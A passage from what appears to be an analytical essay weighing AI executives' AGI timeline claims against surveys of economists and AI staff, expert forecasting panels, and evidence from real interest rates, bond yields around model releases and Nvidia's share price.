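Growth forecasts are an even poorer guide to AGI timelines. The economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid progress and still expected roughly normal growth. Many explained that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably, as Narayanan and Kapoor also argue. When Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, about 84 percent came from individual economists' own uncertainty, 16 percent from disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about how far AI would advance. An employee could therefore expect powerful AI in 2028 and honestly forecast 2.5 percent growth because she thought businesses would be slow to use it.

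Amodei expects businesses to move faster. Karger and colleagues cite his suggestion that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within five years. Even assuming rapid progress, the employees and policy researchers forecast only 8 percent in 2050. His warning about jobs is therefore unusual even among people who work on AI. It isn't obviously a sales pitch, since it frightens people in the towns where Anthropic wants data centers, but employers also learn from it how much labor the product might replace.

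A survey of 27 employees can't settle what AI companies' staff believe. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and 147, or 3 percent, finished. The employees came from well-funded startups as well as the developers of the best models, so few may have worked at Anthropic or OpenAI. Engineers who think AGI is eighteen months away may also have been less willing to spend eight hours on a questionnaire for $100 an hour. Anthropic's staff seem more excited, judging by the internal polls in which they said AI made them 12 times faster. Karger and colleagues also suspect that the historical graphs in the survey kept people's forecasts too close to past growth.

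### Knowledge, selection and interest

Employees and economists barely differ about the next few years. If employees had given much shorter timelines, the reason might have been that they knew more about the models, that they had joined AI companies because they already expected great things, or that their shares biased them. The groups differ more about mid-century: if AI advances rapidly, the employees and policy researchers expect growth of 5.3 percent by then, and the economists expect 3.5 percent.

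Differences in knowledge can explain that gap whichever group is right, because engineers know more about AI and economists know more about how economies absorb new machines. Separate results for the policy researchers would help test the other two explanations. These researchers also chose to work on AI, but most of them presumably own no shares in the companies. Financial interest would be an unlikely cause of the gap if the policy researchers were as optimistic as the employees, and a more likely one if only the employees expected growth above 5 percent.

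Lab chiefs may also honestly disagree with their own staff, since believing that AGI is near probably influences who founds a lab more than who joins one. The gap between Amodei's forecasts and the employees' answers is therefore only weak evidence that he is exaggerating, but it does count against the idea that everyone in the industry can see AGI coming and only outsiders doubt it.

### The expert panel

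The Forecasting Research Institute, where several of Karger's co-authors work, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Every month, the panel collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the round held from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

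The survey defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a top-tenth professional at 90 percent or more of the useful tasks in every mainly nonphysical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, and the chance of it happening by 2039 was 25 percent. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.25 gives an overall chance of about 20 percent by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

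Lab leaders' dates are about two decades earlier than the panel's. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) noticed a similar gap in the panel's first results, when industry leaders were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The real disagreement may be even larger, because the panel's AGI is in some ways an easier target than Amodei's powerful AI, which has to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners.

The groups' other answers show that the public expects less from AI than the experts do, and also likes it less.

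| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Longest software task AI completes that reliably by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| AI's importance by 2040, on a ten-point scale | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Share expecting AI to be good for the United States over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

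On the scale of importance, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, and experts gave level 8 the highest probability, 35 percent. But the experts also gave 35 percent to levels 9 and 10 combined. So the average expert thinks AI is as likely to be far more important than electricity as to be about equally important.

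The panel's forecasts are less useful for judging Huang's claims, because he has usually announced AGI without defining it. He came closest to a testable claim on Fridman's podcast, where the test was a $1 billion company. In late 2025, the panel forecast when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each reach a valuation of $10 billion. The median expert gave the end of 2032 as the date, and only a 5 percent chance of it happening by the end of 2027. This test is harder than Fridman's because it requires three companies, each worth ten times as much, although it allows each company up to five full-time employees.

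People with nothing to sell can still be wrong, and the panel has tended to be too cautious. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent. A reader pointed out that this was 5 problems out of 15 and that earlier models had collectively solved three of them, so the jump was smaller than it sounds. But the panel's spring forecasts were also too cautious. On May 8, before the spring round closed, METR reported that Anthropic's Mythos could reliably complete software tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes, about what the panel expected by the end of December. By December, models were often finishing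 tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the experts' date of 2030 for eight-hour tasks also looks late.

The lab leaders' forecasts are therefore extreme compared with the panel's, but the panel's forecasts have needed revising, always toward those of the lab leaders.

### The complaint about the scenarios

A question from the panel's first round, which used the same slow, moderate and rapid scenarios as Karger and colleagues, drew sharp criticism. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post, objects that even the slow scenario assumes a great deal of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. Respondents were offered no scenario in which AI stalled, and the critic thinks this may have nudged them toward faster forecasts. One of the panel report's authors replied that respondents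 only had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already come true.

The critic also found that the institute had wrongly reported the answers as probabilities. Respondents had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. Suppose a panelist is almost certain that 30 percent of her colleagues will choose "slow" and 70 percent "moderate". She answers 30 percent for "slow", but that is not the probability she assigns to slow progress. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025 and now says that the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid". Karger and colleagues did collect probabilities, so only the complaint about the missing option applies to their survey.

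Wording matters even more for catastrophes. The critic cites a 2023 survey by the same institute, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when respondents were asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they were asked for odds and given examples such as being struck by lightning. Huang's "0% chance" covers only the years to 2030, but whether it looks eccentric or quite normal depends on which of these estimates it is compared with.

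### Forecasters who agree with Amodei

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, are much closer to those of the labs. The group forecasts when an AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in the middle of 2026.

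The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10, 2026. All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline gave only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, which is close to Amodei's January forecast for powerful AI.

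These forecasters sell no models and want AI research to pause, so the labs' commercial interests can't explain why they agree with Amodei. A selection effect might explain it, because people who expect AGI soon are the most likely to spend their careers forecasting it, and this group became known for a scenario called "AI 2027". Their agreement is also not fully independent of the labs, because their main evidence in November was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

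The AI Futures Project made these forecasts about six months after the expert panel's spring round and defined its milestones differently, so the two sets of dates aren't strictly comparable. Still, its forecasts show that people who aren't selling AI can also arrive at dates like Amodei's.

### Why fast growth should raise interest rates

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money if they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation, is the best measure of what investors expect from AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so rates rise until enough people are willing to save. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have no reason to save, so that expectation should push rates up too.

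The simplest version of the argument is a standard formula:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

Here r is the real interest rate and g is yearly growth in the average person's consumption. ρ (rho) measures how much people prefer having money now, partly because they might not be alive later. σ (sigma) measures how willing they are to move spending from one year to another. Chow and colleagues take ρ as 1 percent and σ as 1. If growth is 1 percent, the real interest rate is 1 + 1 = 2 percent, which is fairly normal. If AI raises growth to 30 percent, the rate is 1 + 30 = 31 percent, which would be unheard of.

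A risk of extinction raises ρ, and each 1 percent of yearly risk adds about one percentage point to the interest rate. Amodei puts the risk that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent. He hasn't claimed that all of this risk falls within the next ten years, but if it did, it would come to about 1 to 3 percent a year, and investors who agreed with him would demand interest rates 1 to 3 percentage points higher.

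Most investors would be unsure about growth, and this weakens the signal a good deal. Suppose, with the same values of ρ and σ, that they see some chance of growth jumping immediately to 30 percent a year for ten years, and otherwise expect it to stay at 1 percent. The formula's underlying logic gives these rates for a ten-year bond:

| Chance of explosive growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
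| 10 percent | 3.0% |
| 50 percent | 8.5% |
| Certain | 31.3% |

Interest rates rise slowly at first as explosive growth becomes more probable, because savers value a bond's payment most if they stay relatively poor. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely, but they are compatible with a 10 percent chance of it.

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first published the argument online, real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the markets were badly wrong. Real rates have risen three to four percentage points since 2021. Halperin told Roytburg that spending on data centers explains some of the rise, but that rates are still far too low for a singularity. By his rule of thumb, every extra point of growth should add about a point to real rates, so the growth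 Altman and Amodei describe would mean rates near 10 percent.

Halperin co-authored both the survey with Karger and the interest-rate argument, but the two use entirely different evidence. Both suggest that the labs' economic forecasts are very unusual. An executive who was sure that growth would soon reach 10 percent could expect a thirty-year loan at today's fixed rates to be a bargain, so his personal borrowing would be better evidence of his beliefs than another interview.

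The theory has some support in the data. Using inflation-protected bonds and surveys covering 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real rates tended to be higher where forecasters expected faster growth. But they also list exceptions to the theory. If people mainly want to be richer than their neighbors, growth that enriches everyone won't make them save less. They may also still want to save if AI keeps producing new things they want to buy, and great uncertainty can make them save more.

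The economist Caleb Maresca built a model in which the theory fails for another reason. In the model, AI makes the owners of risky investments rich, while people who buy safe bonds gain little or lose income. Growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls nearly to zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If Maresca is right, low rates aren't much evidence that investors doubt the labs.

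### Bond yields around model releases

A bond's yield is the return a buyer gets at its current price. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how US government bond yields changed when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI released important models. The latest version covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. On average, yields fell around a release, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

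To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi compared the release dates with 5,000 sets of dates drawn at random from the same years. They also corrected for having tested many bonds. Within 15 trading days on either side of a release, a change this large would occur by chance only about 4 percent of the time. Within 30 days on either side, it would occur by chance 13 percent of the time, so the result for the longer period is not convincing.

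They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. The site's median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the 30 releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17. If investors expect faster AI to bring faster growth, the simple formula predicts the opposite. Halperin's explanation is that "the market on average has been disappointed" by the new models. Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release lowered expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or nearly 1.5 points over all 30. Andrews and Farboodi find that surprisingly large and discuss several other explanations.

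One explanation is Maresca's model. Another, from the economist Ricardo Caballero, is that AI enriches people who save most of what they gain. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, published in The Two Cents, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron question the gloomy reading and propose that AI makes the government's debts easier to repay.

| Explanation | Why yields would fall | How well it fits |
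|---|---|---|
| Disappointment | Investors expect less growth | Badly, since yields fell most when forecasters saw good news |
| Less fear of extremes | Extinction, or wealth so great that money is useless, looks less likely | Only in part |
| Unequal gains | The people who buy safe bonds expect to be poorer | Possible, but untested here |
| More saving | The newly rich buy bonds | Possible, but untested here |
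| Safer government debt | Growth brings in more taxes | Poorly, since the cost of insuring against a US default hardly changed |

Andrews and Farboodi argue that extinction risk alone can't explain the changes in bond prices. Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds would both be worthless if everyone died, so a change in the chance of extinction should move their prices in the same proportion. But around the releases, long-term ordinary bonds rose in price relative to inflation-protected ones, so investors must also have changed their expectations about futures in which humanity survives.

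None of the explanations easily accounts for why yields did not rise around the 13 slower releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases brought some good news, because forecasters became slightly more confident around them that human-level AI would arrive before 2040. Another puzzle, reported in Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), is that yields fell around releases of models that companies keep on their own servers but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

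The study is decent evidence that investors with no particular interest in technology companies treat new models as news about the whole economy. That counts against the view that AGI is only a story told to sell shares. But the study can't show whether investors agree with Amodei, Huang or neither, because the fall in yields could mean either faster or slower growth.

### Share prices after Huang's declarations

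If Huang announced AGI to raise Nvidia's share price, it didn't work. Roytburg reports that the shares fell 0.3 percent after he told Fridman in March that AGI had arrived. They fell 2 percent on September 8, the first day of trading after his post about Astra. The same day, shares rose 15 percent at CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, and 2 percent at the Japanese investor SoftBank. Both companies depend heavily on OpenAI.

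The analyst Gil Luria thought investors were reacting to OpenAI having the best model for the first time in about a year. He also thought Nvidia had become "too big to grow", so traders sell its shares to buy more exciting ones. If so, CoreWeave's shares rose because of Astra itself, not Huang's opinion of it, but two days of trading are too few to tell. Andrews and Farboodi's larger sample is consistent with his view, since they found no clear reaction in Nvidia's shares to new models of any kind.

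Halperin raises the possibility that real AGI could make Nvidia's shares fall by pushing up interest rates. A share is worth what the company's future profits are worth today, and higher interest rates reduce that value. At a rate of 2 percent, $100 of profit due in ten years is worth $82 now. At 11 percent it is worth $35, so the expected profit would have to more than double to keep the share price the same. A falling share price therefore doesn't prove that investors disbelieved Huang, though a fall of 0.3 percent is probably noise.

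The poor response in March is slight evidence that Huang was not trying only to lift Nvidia's shares, since that aim would have given him little reason to make the same announcement again in September. He may have had other commercial reasons, such as pleasing OpenAI, a customer whose partners' shares did go up.
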